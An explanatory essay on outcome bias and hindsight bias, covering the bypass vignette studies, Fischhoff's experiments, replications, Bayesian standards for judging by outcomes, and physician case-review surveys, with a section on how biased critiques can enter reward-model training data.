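# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in expert critiques of past decisions

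## What outcome bias and hindsight bias are, and how critiques become training data

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows about the decision. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning a result, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Both can distort any review done after the event, whether by a hospital committee, a court or an audit inspector. They can also affect people who mark mistakes in the work of AI systems, and developers then use those marks to train other systems. Both biases pull reviewers away from judging a decision by its ex ante quality, which is how good it was given only the information that the decision maker had, or could reasonably have obtained, at the time.

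### The bypass case

A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version of the story the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave both versions to 20 undergraduates and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. A study of this type, in which people judge written cases that are identical except for one detail, is a vignette experiment. The gap between the two averages is an outcome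 effect, the neutral name for any difference in ratings between judges who learn of different outcomes, justified or not. To call it a bias one has to show that the outcome told the judge nothing useful, which is why the 8% is in the story. (When the risk is unknown, a death can be fair evidence about it.)

The students read 15 medical cases, including seven pairs that differed only in the result, and on average they rated the successful version of a pair 0.70 points higher. They gave the successful version the higher rating in 44% of comparisons and the failed version in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered their rating of the first version and repeated it for the second. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven who said no still showed the effect. Four of the eight thought they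 had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher.

Two of the later experiments rule out the explanation that the students didn't believe the story and may have assumed that the physician knew something more or had botched the surgery. In one, 40 people judged choices between sums of money, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result, so there was nothing further to know. A man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. The result of a rejected gamble mattered too, since a man who took the sure $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. In the other experiment, with 29 people, the instructions said that the physician never performs the procedure and has no say in who does. Baron and Hershey also dropped the ratings of anyone who thought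 outcomes should count. Outcomes still shifted the remaining ratings by 2.9 points on the same 60-point range, and shifted predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points out of 100. Those shifts are small, though they again come from people who saw both versions.

Showing people both versions might hint that the outcome matters, so in the last of the five experiments each of 111 students saw only one. Another student had drawn cards on behalf of both of them, once from an ordinary deck, half red, and once from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition, with red winning $20. Each participant had to say whether to let that student choose again. Willingness mostly rose or stayed the same after two wins, and mostly fell or stayed the same after two losses. This is backwards when the mystery deck came first, because a red card from an unknown deck is a reason to draw from it again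 and a black card is a reason to switch. The other student always switched, which was a better choice after a loss than after a win.

In the remaining experiment, with 41 people, Baron and Hershey tested a possible mechanism. They suspected that a death during surgery draws attention to the argument against operating, which existed all along, so they asked people to rate how much weight each argument should get. For physicians' decisions about surgery, arguments for the choice got more weight after a success. They found no such shift for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, although the outcome effect still occurred. They could not explain the discrepancy, so shifting attention accounts for at most part of the effect.

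### Replications of the bypass case

The original result is widely cited but came from only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants, each of whom read one version. They preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after death. The Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation) was 1.10, which is large by the standards of psychology. When the patient made the decision, d was 0.77. Ratings were also nearly twice as spread out after a death, so readers disagreed more about the physician's decision when the result was bad.

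Most participants in this replication, unlike the Pennsylvania students, said that outcomes *should* count; the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale. The effect was still there among those who clearly disagreed, though they numbered only 44 (d = 0.64, with a wide margin of error). When participants explained their ratings in writing, only about one in six gave the outcome as the reason. Neither this study nor the original had a group that learned no outcome, so neither shows whether success raises the rating, death lowers it, or both.

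*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the case in a survey of 2,058 Americans, and again with the same people some weeks later. The comparison was not clean, because the stated risk of death was 8% in the story where the operation succeeded and 2% in the one where the patient died. This difference, which may have been a mistake, should have raised ratings in the failure story, since operating at a 2% risk is the better decision. Respondents still rated the decision lower when the patient died.

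| Physician decides on the bypass | Stated risk | Mean after success | Mean after death | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students who saw both versions | 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 345 online participants | 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first round | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Toubia and colleagues, second round | 8% / 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

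All of these readers were lay people. Studies of professionals, who might be expected to know better, come later.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias concerns a different judgment, the probability of the event. The standard design is older than the bypass case and includes people who learn no outcome. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprint 2003), gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage allowed four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating that one of the endings had happened. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then assigned probabilities to all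 four endings based on the passage.

Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3% among students who read no ending and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six such comparisons over four events, with 24 reported endings in total. Reporting an ending raised its average probability in all 24 cases, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. It roughly doubled the odds, with a larger multiplier for less likely endings.

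The students also rated the relevance of each sentence in the passage. One sentence described how British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated it 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 from those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from those who read no ending. The reported outcome therefore changed which facts seemed important as well as how likely the outcome seemed. This matters for critiques because the writer has to pick out the important facts.

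Trying to ignore the outcome did not significantly reduce this effect. Fischhoff told a new group to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their probabilities for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high, compared with 10.8 for people given no such instruction. Another group, asked to guess the answers of students who had not been told the ending, overestimated by 8.7 points. A reviewer does something very similar to this last task when deciding what a colleague should have foreseen.

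Later results are more mixed than the textbook version suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and a d of 0.60. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in their planned comparisons, and a d of only 0.12 when they pooled everything. (The other failure is very similar and may be an earlier report of the same project.) These replications test one particular experiment, and the wider literature is large. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* (1991) and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues pooled 95 in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*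 (2004) and found a mean d of 0.39. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35. The bias looks real but modest on average. Fischhoff adds in his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that researchers have found it in many kinds of settings outside the laboratory.

### How one bias feeds the other

A bad result can lower the rating of a decision by two routes. It can make the harm seem more probable than it was, so that the decision looks reckless. Or it can lower the rating directly, even when the judge has the right probability in front of them. Write R(p, o) for the rating a judge gives when they believe the risk of death was p and know that the outcome was o. Let p₁ be the risk they would infer after a success and p₂ the risk they would infer after a death. Then the whole outcome effect splits exactly:

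R(p₁, success) − R(p₂, death) = [R(p₁, success) − R(p₂, success)] + [R(p₂, success) − R(p₂, death)]

The left bracket is the contribution from the change in believed risk. When nothing justifies that change, it is hindsight bias. The right bracket is the direct effect of the outcome with the believed risk held fixed, which Baron and Hershey set out to isolate. They printed the 8% to make p₁ and p₂ equal, so that the left bracket would be zero. They concede that this may not work perfectly, since a reader can see the figure and not believe it.

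Reviewers of real decisions are rarely given a figure like the 8%. They must estimate the risk from a chart or a log, already knowing what happened. Suppose, as an illustration, that learning of the death doubled the odds a reviewer assigned to it, roughly as learning the outcome did for Fischhoff's students. A true risk of 8% would then look like about 15%. The reviewer would rate the decision lower because the risk seemed higher, and knowing the outcome would also lower the rating directly. So the bypass experiments may well understate the effect of knowing the outcome in practice, although they cannot show by how much.

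### From a critique to a trained model

A critique is a written assessment of what was right or wrong with a decision or piece of work, and why. AI developers collect large numbers of critiques, along with the marks and scores that go with them. Practice varies a good deal, and many projects skip some steps, but the basic process is as follows.

1. A reviewer receives something to assess. It may be a human case, such as a medical record, or a transcript, which is the log of what an AI system wrote and did while working on a task.
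2. The reviewer marks the errors. An error annotation is a label that shows where a mistake occurred, often with its type and a reason: "step 14, wrong dose, ignored the kidney results". If the system failed at the task, the job may be failure attribution, which means naming the step that caused the failure (or the agent, where several AI programs worked together).
3. The reviewer writes out the reasons, and this text is the critique proper.
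4. The reviewer gives a score, or says which of two pieces of work is better.
5. Developers train a model on these judgments. A reward model learns to output a score for new work. A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning and not only the final answer, so it needs labels on the steps. A critic model learns from the written reasons and produces critiques of its own.
6. Developers train another model against the reward model. The new model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the new model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A critic model can also take part here, by pointing out flaws for the new model to fix or by helping human reviewers to find them.

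The arithmetic of step 5 is simple. If the reviewers gave scores, training pushes the reward model's output towards the score, usually by shrinking the squared difference between them. If they gave preferences, a common choice is to assume that a reviewer prefers work A to work B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. Training then adjusts r to make the preferences that reviewers actually expressed as probable as possible. Nothing in either formula separates a low mark for bad reasoning from a low mark for bad luck. Unless the developers record what the reviewer knew, the two look the same from here on.

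A reviewer can learn the outcome at any of the first four steps. They may know before reading that the case went wrong, because someone chose it for that reason. The material may include the outcome, as when a medical record ends with the patient's death or a transcript ends with a failed test or an angry customer. Whoever set up the task may have supplied the correct answer with the transcript, and in failure attribution, reviewers learn of the failure from the instructions. A reviewer who starts without knowing the outcome can still read to the end, then go back and revise the marks, reasons or score. Blinding means withholding the outcome until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and to be complete it has to cover all four steps.

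A reviewer should know the outcome when the label records whether the final answer is right. The problem arises when the label is meant to grade a choice made partway through, under uncertainty, and the reviewer grades it by the outcome. Readers of the bypass story were judging a physician described in a short paragraph, so it is an inference that annotators of AI transcripts are swayed by outcomes to the same degree.

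If the reviewer in steps 1 to 4 is a language model, the human results apply even less directly. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer the bypass question as each of their survey participants would, based on that person's other answers. The simulated participants approved of the operation whether the patient lived or died, with no significant difference between the two outcomes. But the model was imitating people responding to a short vignette, which is a different task from finding the mistake in a long transcript that ends in failure.

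## When a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision

If all a reviewer knows about an operation is that the patient died, the reviewer can reasonably think a little worse of the surgeon than if the patient had lived, because careless surgery kills more often than careful surgery. Before calling an outcome effect a bias, then, a researcher needs a standard for how much the outcome should have changed the reviewer's judgment.

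### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey sort the facts about a decision by who has them. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time, such as how the patient looked that morning. Judge information is what only the reviewer knows, including the outcome. Joint information is what both have, like the 8% risk in the bypass case. The outcome did not exist when the decision maker chose, so it cannot make the choice better or worse, but it can be a clue to actor information. A reviewer who doesn't know what risk the surgeon saw may reasonably suppose that it was higher if the patient died. If the reviewer already has all the information the surgeon had, the death adds no evidence about the decision.

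Many experiments leave open whether a bad result was fair evidence of a bad decision. In a study by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), which Baron and Hershey discuss, nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed railing down. In some versions the patient then fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. The result changed how probable the nurses thought the harm had been and how responsible they thought the colleague was. This might be hindsight bias, but it might also be sound inference. The colleague would have known whether the patient was alert, while the nurses reading the account did not, and a fall is some evidence that the patient was confused or restless.

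Courts disagree about the same problem. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, an American case from 1988, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. Most of the appeals judges held that this was irrelevant because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin (2016) opens *Hindsight Evidence* with this case and argues that courts should admit outcomes more often than they do. The dissenters have a good point about what Baron and Hershey call actor information, since witnesses disputed what the officer saw. Once the jury has settled that question, the majority's principle applies, and the missing weapon should make no further difference.

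### How far the verdict should move

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the proper shift. Imagine a hospital where 10% of decisions are careless. Harm follows 30% of the careless decisions and 10% of the careful ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 are careless and 30 of those end in harm, while 900 are careful and 90 of those end in harm. So 30 of the 120 harmful cases involved carelessness:

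P(careless | harm) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 25%

Harm should therefore raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the decision was careless from 10% to 25%. Three out of four harmful cases still followed a careful decision. A good result should lower the estimate only slightly, from 10% to about 8%.

The calculation is easier to reuse when written as odds. The odds of carelessness after the outcome equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of harm after a careless decision divided by the chance of harm after a careful one. Here the ratio is 30% / 10% = 3, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. In Wittlin's example, half of all decisions are bad, and bad results follow 75% of the bad decisions and 25% of the good ones. The ratio is again 3, but a bad result raises the probability of a bad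 decision from 50% to 75%, so the same harm justifies a much harsher verdict where bad decisions are common.

Now suppose that the file already contains exactly what the surgeon did and everything the surgeon knew. The chance of harm depends on that conduct, and it does not change with the label that a reviewer attaches to it afterwards:

P(harm | this conduct, careless) = P(harm | this conduct, careful)

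When the likelihood ratio is 1, a bad result doesn't change the odds that the decision was bad. Wittlin gives the example of a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. His chance of losing was 52.6% regardless of the result, so a win or a loss cannot help a court decide whether the bet was prudent. A single outcome also cannot settle a question of value for money. If one treatment costs $1,000,000 and saves 25% of patients, and another costs $50,000 and saves 15%, a particular patient's survival doesn't show which treatment the doctor should have chosen.

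Most real files fall in between, and the ratio moves towards 1 as the file becomes more complete. Wittlin compares this to testimony that the red car ran the stop sign, which is valuable until someone produces a video. Baron and Hershey likewise allow that reviewers may have to rely on outcomes when they have little else, especially if decision makers have a motive to mislead reviewers about what they knew.

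The severity of an injury is separate evidence from the fact that it occurred. Baron and Hershey accept severity as a clue to negligence when it is hard to find out what the actor knew, but this only works if carelessness makes injuries worse as well as more frequent. Suppose a quarter of all injuries at the imaginary hospital are permanent, whether or not anyone was careless. Permanent injury then follows 7.5% of careless decisions and 2.5% of careful ones. The ratio is still 3 and the chance of carelessness is still 25%, the same as for a temporary injury, so a reviewer who is harsher because the injury is permanent is making a mistake. If instead 40% of the injuries after careless decisions are permanent but only 20% of those after careful ones, the ratio for a permanent injury rises to 6 and the chance of carelessness to 40%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the kind of accident.

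A reviewer can also count the same harm twice. Every negligence suit involves an alleged injury, as Wittlin notes, so the injury cannot distinguish one suit from another. A reviewer at the imaginary hospital who sees only cases that ended in harm should start from 25%, because that figure already takes the harm into account. If the reviewer then multiplies the odds by 3 because this patient was harmed, the figure wrongly rises to 50%.

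### Defences of judging by outcomes

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome, and objected that other researchers' studies of the practice had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply with nearly the same title, *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". This fails as an objection to the Bayesian standard, because if bad decisions make harm more likely, then harm makes it more likely that the decision was bad. It would be a fallacy to treat the harm as proof, or to ignore the starting odds. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether they are wrong to do so, which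 is easier to accept.

Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, goes much further and argues that hindsight bias is often perfectly rational. One of his arguments concerns what the people involved knew at the time. Jurors in a well-known experiment on a train derailment read expert testimony and a safety board's warning about the track, but a long-serving railroad employee would have seen things that no briefing could convey. Because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a juror who learns that the train derailed should think it more likely that the employees had evidence of the danger.

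Hedden's other argument applies even when reviewers have all of the evidence, because they can still be unsure what it supports. He imagines someone who has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has half forgotten how to run the analysis. One way of running it gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. On learning that an exposed person did get the cancer, the analyst should conclude that the first calculation was almost certainly right. Hedden doubts that even a perfect reasoner would have known this in advance, since a flawless logician should distrust her own proof if she learns that her coffee contained a drug that causes subtle errors in 99% of people. Human reviewers, in any case, are not flawless. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to memory. People who trust their own judgment but are unsure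 how strongly they expected an event should raise their estimate of that expectation once the event has happened.

A short calculation shows how large a shift this second argument can justify. Let S be the probability that the evidence really supports. The reviewer is unsure of S, and their uncertainty has mean m and variance v. If the reviewer trusts the evidence, so that events with S = 30% happen 30% of the time, then learning that the event happened should change their estimate of S to

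E(S | event) = E(S²) / E(S) = m + v/m

The justified rise is v/m. In Fischhoff's experiment with the four possible endings to a war, the average starting probability must have been about 25%, and reading an ending raised it by 10.8 points. That rise would be justified if a reader's uncertainty about S had a standard deviation of about 16 points. That much doubt is not absurd after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The larger jump for a British victory would require a standard deviation of about 28 points, which is harder to defend. Hedden may therefore be right about a good part of the effect. However, students also guessed too high when estimating the answers of other people who had read the same passage. Most of the reported endings were false, so even a reasonable inference could mislead the students. This is less of a concern when reviewing something that did happen.

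In the formula, v is zero when the file states the odds and the reviewer has no reason to doubt them, so no rise is justified. Hedden defends changes in believed probability, but he gives no reason to mark down a gamble with known odds because it lost, as people did in the roulette experiment. He also concedes that people may shift their beliefs too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that psychologists often recognise Hedden's two points already and design their studies around them, and that ample evidence of both biases remains. For example, Baron and Hershey tried to rule out hidden information in their studies of outcome bias.

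The two arguments differ in strength when the decision maker is an AI system. A full log normally contains everything the system read and did during a task, so a failure reveals little about what else it might have known. But a reviewer who cannot tell whether a line of code is correct still learns something from a failed test. If the reviewer is grading a gamble with clear odds, the result should not count as evidence about the decision. These conclusions come from reasoning about the task, not from studies of how annotators behave.

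### Reacting too little

If a bad outcome justifies some change of opinion, people can also change their opinion too little. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, call this reverse outcome bias. They studied people judging whether an auditor had been negligent after an audit had turned out badly. They compared how much each person's opinion changed with how much it should have changed under Bayes's rule, given that person's prior beliefs, so nobody counted as biased merely for being suspicious of auditors to begin with.

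Peecher and Piercey based their prediction on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. They expected people to be too harsh when the Bayesian probability of negligence is low and too lenient when it is high, and they found both errors, in detailed cases and in abstract ones. *Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007) puts the crossover at about 40%. People would therefore tend to judge the surgeon in the hospital example, at 25%, too harshly and the decision maker in Wittlin's example, at 75%, too leniently.

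Grenier and colleagues found that most of the remedies for outcome bias in the earlier literature, which work by making people rely less on outcomes, reduced error when the probability that the auditor was at fault was below 40% and increased it when the probability was higher. The usual threshold in a civil court is more likely than not, so the higher range includes every case the auditor should lose.

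The mechanism is uncertain. Peecher and Piercey found the pattern in foresight as well as in hindsight, so it may reflect how people handle probabilities in general more than the effect of knowing a result. Random error in answers on a scale with fixed ends would also pull them towards the middle and produce a similar pattern. The finding also concerns incomplete files. When the likelihood ratio is 1, the result is not evidence about the quality of the decision, so reviewers cannot react to it too little.

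### Testing whether an outcome effect is an error

Kneer and Skoczeń point out in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* that a bias is always relative to some standard. One possible standard is the judge's own. In one of their experiments, 169 people read about a farmer who houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. In one version nothing happens, and in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Readers of the fatal version thought a flood had been more likely and that the farmer was more negligent. They also blamed her more (d = 0.70) and wanted a heavier punishment (d = 1.18).

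These readers may believe that results should count. To test this, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 other people both versions side by side. The effects shrank to 0.49 for blame and 0.63 for punishment, and ratings of the objective likelihood of a flood no longer differed significantly. About 80% gave the two farmers the same probabilities, to within five points on a 100-point slider, and a similar share rated them equally negligent, but only 49% gave them the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people who let the outcome influence their judgments of probability or negligence are breaking a rule they themselves accept, whereas the ordinary idea of deserved punishment includes results. The law agrees with the majority about negligence. Peters writes in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* that jurors are supposed to judge the reasonableness of the conduct and not its outcome.

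The side-by-side comparison has limits. Some people may give equal ratings only to look consistent, and a stubborn bias can survive the comparison, as it did among Baron and Hershey's students. It works best after some more basic checks:

1. Look at what the judges had to rate. If it was punishment, or whether a final answer was correct, the outcome may be a proper part of the question. The remaining steps are for ratings of the decision itself, or of how foreseeable the result was.
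2. Compare the judges' file with what the decision maker had. If the file contains all of it, including the odds, any difference between outcomes is an error. The roulette experiment meets this condition. So does the bypass case, unless readers had good reason to disbelieve the 8%. (Baron and Hershey count disbelief without good reason as a bias too.)
3. If the file leaves something out, or leaves the judges to estimate the odds, work out how much movement is right. This means asking for their beliefs before they learn the result, applying Bayes's rule, and comparing the answer with what they say afterwards. A study without such a benchmark, like the one with the nurses, has found an outcome effect and may or may not have found a bias.
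4. If there is no way to get a benchmark, show some judges both versions. Those who say the difference should not be there have identified an error by their own standard. If they defend it, the question stays open, because they may be wrong about what the outcome can tell them.

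## Experiments with physicians who judge the same care with different outcomes

Physicians know far more medicine than the lay readers of the bypass story, and many review colleagues' cases as part of their job. In most experiments, they still rate identical care lower when the patient does badly. The exceptions give some idea of when the outcome affects their ratings.

### Temporary and permanent injuries

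In the best-known of these experiments, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 real cases in which an anesthetic had harmed a patient and classed each injury as temporary or permanent. For every case they wrote a twin, identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite severity. They split the originals and twins at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose. The anesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

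Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The two shifts were similar in size but opposite in direction, which suggests that the reviewers were not simply reacting to invented endings that seemed odd. Odd endings should have moved ratings the same way in both sets of cases.

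People often misquote this result, which is a difference of about 30 percentage points. In its summary of Caplan and colleagues, for example, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality wrote that reviewers were "approximately 30% more likely" to find the care substandard when the outcome was severe. If, for example, 60% of reviewers call the care appropriate after a temporary injury and 29% do so after a permanent one, the share who withhold that rating rises from 40% to 71%, a relative increase of more than three quarters. Some of those reviewers may also have answered "impossible to judge", so a fall in "appropriate" ratings doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in "substandard" ones.

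Every patient in this experiment was harmed, so it measures the effect of a worse injury and cannot show how reviewers would have judged the same care if the patient had been unharmed. It also cannot show whether permanent injuries make reviewers harsh or temporary ones make them lenient. Severity can be fair evidence of carelessness, but the link would have to be strong to justify a shift this large. If one reviewer's confidence that the care was appropriate fell from 60% to 29%, then by Bayes's rule the odds of an injury being permanent would have to be about 3.7 times higher after poor care than after good care to justify the change. That ratio seems high when the case summary already describes what the anesthesiologist did, but Caplan and colleagues did not ask their reviewers what they believed about it.

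*Interpreting the fetal heart rate tracing. Effect of knowledge of neonatal outcome* (1998) describes a stricter test, in which the same obstetricians judged both versions of a case. The researchers chose ten case histories in which a doctor had to decide between delivering the baby and letting labour continue, and made a sham copy of each with the opposite outcome for the newborn. Thirty-six obstetricians reviewed two pairs each, with a month between the true version and the sham. They were more likely to say that the doctor had made the wrong decision when the baby did badly (P < 0.001).

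They were also more likely to see evidence of oxygen shortage in the heart rate tracing (P = 0.007), although the tracing was identical. The reported ending similarly changed how Fischhoff's students read their passage. Using the outcome to interpret the tracing is partly defensible, because a sick newborn is some evidence that the baby was short of oxygen, which can help a reviewer who is unsure how to read an ambiguous tracing. But the treating doctor had to read it without knowing the outcome.

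### Adding a group that learns no outcome

Two surveys of emergency medicine included a group that learned no outcome, which the anesthesia and obstetrics experiments lacked. For *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, Gupta, Schriger and Tabas (2011) wrote six cases in which the care ranged from poor to outstanding, and 587 emergency physicians completed the survey. Some physicians learned no outcomes, and the others read a mixture of good and bad ones. Everyone rated the care in words (poor, below average, average, good, outstanding) and on a scale from 0 to 100.

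In all six cases, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. When the care was of middling quality, the outcome shifted ratings by about one verbal category, such as from average to good. The shift was smaller when the care was clearly good or bad. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that a few especially biased physicians were producing the effect, so a hospital could not eliminate the problem by dropping its worst reviewers.

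For *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) translated four of the six cases and adapted them to Dutch guidelines. Their 191 participants were mostly emergency physicians, with some general practitioners. For each case, the survey software randomly assigned a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, so one physician could see all three conditions. The participants rated the quality of care, said whether it was adequate, and estimated the probability of a bad outcome. The probability estimates measure hindsight bias separately from the judgments of care.

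| Case, with the quality its writers intended | Rated adequate after good / no / bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome after good / no / bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | no significant difference | 7.4% / 6.6% / 8.0% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% / 84% / 44% | 20.0% / 14.9% / 32.4% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% / 31% / 9% | 31.5% / 32.1% / 43.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% / 8% / 5% | 38.2% / 49.2% / 62.2% |

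In the bad-outcome version of the abdominal case, the patient turned out to have a perforated appendix. Fewer than half of the physicians who read this version judged the care adequate, compared with more than four in five of those who read no outcome. The headache case showed no outcome effect on any measure. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome in that case was rare and that every physician recognised this, whichever version they read.

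### Whether success helps more than failure hurts

The two surveys seem to disagree about whether good or bad outcomes affect ratings more. Gupta and colleagues found that a good outcome raised ratings by more than a bad outcome lowered them. The chest pain case in the Dutch survey fits that pattern, since a good outcome raised ratings by 16 points and a bad one lowered them by 3. But bad outcomes had the larger effect in the abdominal case (a gain of 4 and a loss of 40) and the trauma case (a gain of 12 and a loss of 22).

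The starting rating may help explain why good and bad outcomes shifted physicians' judgments by different amounts. In the abdominal case, 84% already called the care adequate, so a good outcome could add at most 16 points, while a bad one could take away 84. In the chest pain case, the rating started at 8% and had almost no room to fall. But the starting rating doesn't explain the trauma case, where the rating began at 31% and fell further than it rose, even though it had more than twice as much room to rise as to fall.

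The trauma result could easily be due to chance, however. If the software divided the 191 participants evenly, about 64 read each version of a case. On that assumption, the loss exceeded the gain by 10 points in the trauma case, with a 95% interval from about −17 to 37. For chest pain, the difference was −13 points (−31 to 5). Only the abdominal case showed a clear difference, of 36 points (13 to 59).

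Comparing odds instead of percentages partly corrects for the limited room at the ends of a scale. In the abdominal case, a good outcome multiplied the odds of an "adequate" verdict by about 1.4, and a bad outcome divided them by about 6.7. The bad outcome still had the larger effect, but with so few readers the asymmetry now falls just short of statistical significance. The starting point therefore accounts for the chest pain result and a good part of the abdominal one. It does not account for the trauma result, which may not need explaining.

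Two differences in method could explain some of what is left. Gupta and colleagues reported the asymmetry for ratings of quality, whereas the Dutch percentages come from a yes-or-no question. If most physicians consider a case just barely adequate, a slightly lower opinion changes many answers, while a slightly higher one changes almost none. The groups that learned no outcome also differed. In the American survey, physicians in this group saw no outcomes for any case, while a Dutch physician might read that one patient died and then learn nothing about the next. Perhaps some Dutch physicians took silence to mean that the patient was fine, which would bring the "no outcome" ratings close to the "good outcome" ones. This is a guess that neither survey tested.

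Gupta's survey had three times as many participants and more cases, so it is the better guide to the average. But the Dutch figures are a reason to doubt that physicians always show the asymmetry, which probably depends on the case.

Knowing the outcome could move reviewers toward or away from the quality of care each case was meant to show. In the abdominal case, where the care was meant to be good, learning of a bad outcome led many physicians to the wrong verdict. In the chest pain case, where the care was meant to be poor, physicians who read that the patient did well erred most often, with 24% calling the care adequate. Only 5% of those who read of a bad outcome did so, the smallest share of any group. But a correct verdict reached because the patient did badly is little evidence of reviewing skill, and the intended quality was itself only the judgment of the people who wrote the cases.

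### Estimates of the risk

In the abdominal case, physicians who read about a bad outcome estimated the risk at 32.4%, more than double the 14.9% estimated by those who read no outcome. A bad outcome raised the estimate by 11 percentage points in the trauma case and 13 in the chest pain case. A good outcome should lower the estimate if hindsight works in both directions, but it clearly did so only in the chest pain case. In the abdominal case, the estimate was slightly higher with a good outcome than with no outcome.

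Plaum and colleagues call these shifts hindsight bias. Hedden's defence of such shifts makes this harder to establish, because the size of the justified rise depends on how unsure the reviewer was of the true risk. Nobody measured that uncertainty, but disagreement among colleagues gives a rough idea of it. In the abdominal case, the published interval for physicians who read no outcome implies that their estimates had a standard deviation of about 16 points. By the formula for the justified rise (v/m), a physician that unsure could justifiably raise the estimate by about 18 points after a bad outcome. The actual rise was 17.5 points. For trauma and chest pain, the same calculation would justify larger rises than those observed.

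Because the physicians' risk estimates vary so much, the estimates alone cannot prove an error, but they don't rule one out either. People's answers differ for reasons other than honest uncertainty, such as hasty guessing or different habits with percentages, so the spread may exaggerate how unsure a careful physician should be. If a physician has good reason to conclude that the patient's symptoms were more alarming than they first seemed, a somewhat harsher verdict on the care is also reasonable.

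In the Dutch survey, Plaum and colleagues measured both the risk estimate and the verdict but analysed them separately. To isolate the direct effect of the outcome on the verdict, they would have to compare physicians who gave the same risk estimate but read different outcomes, which would take little work with data of this kind.

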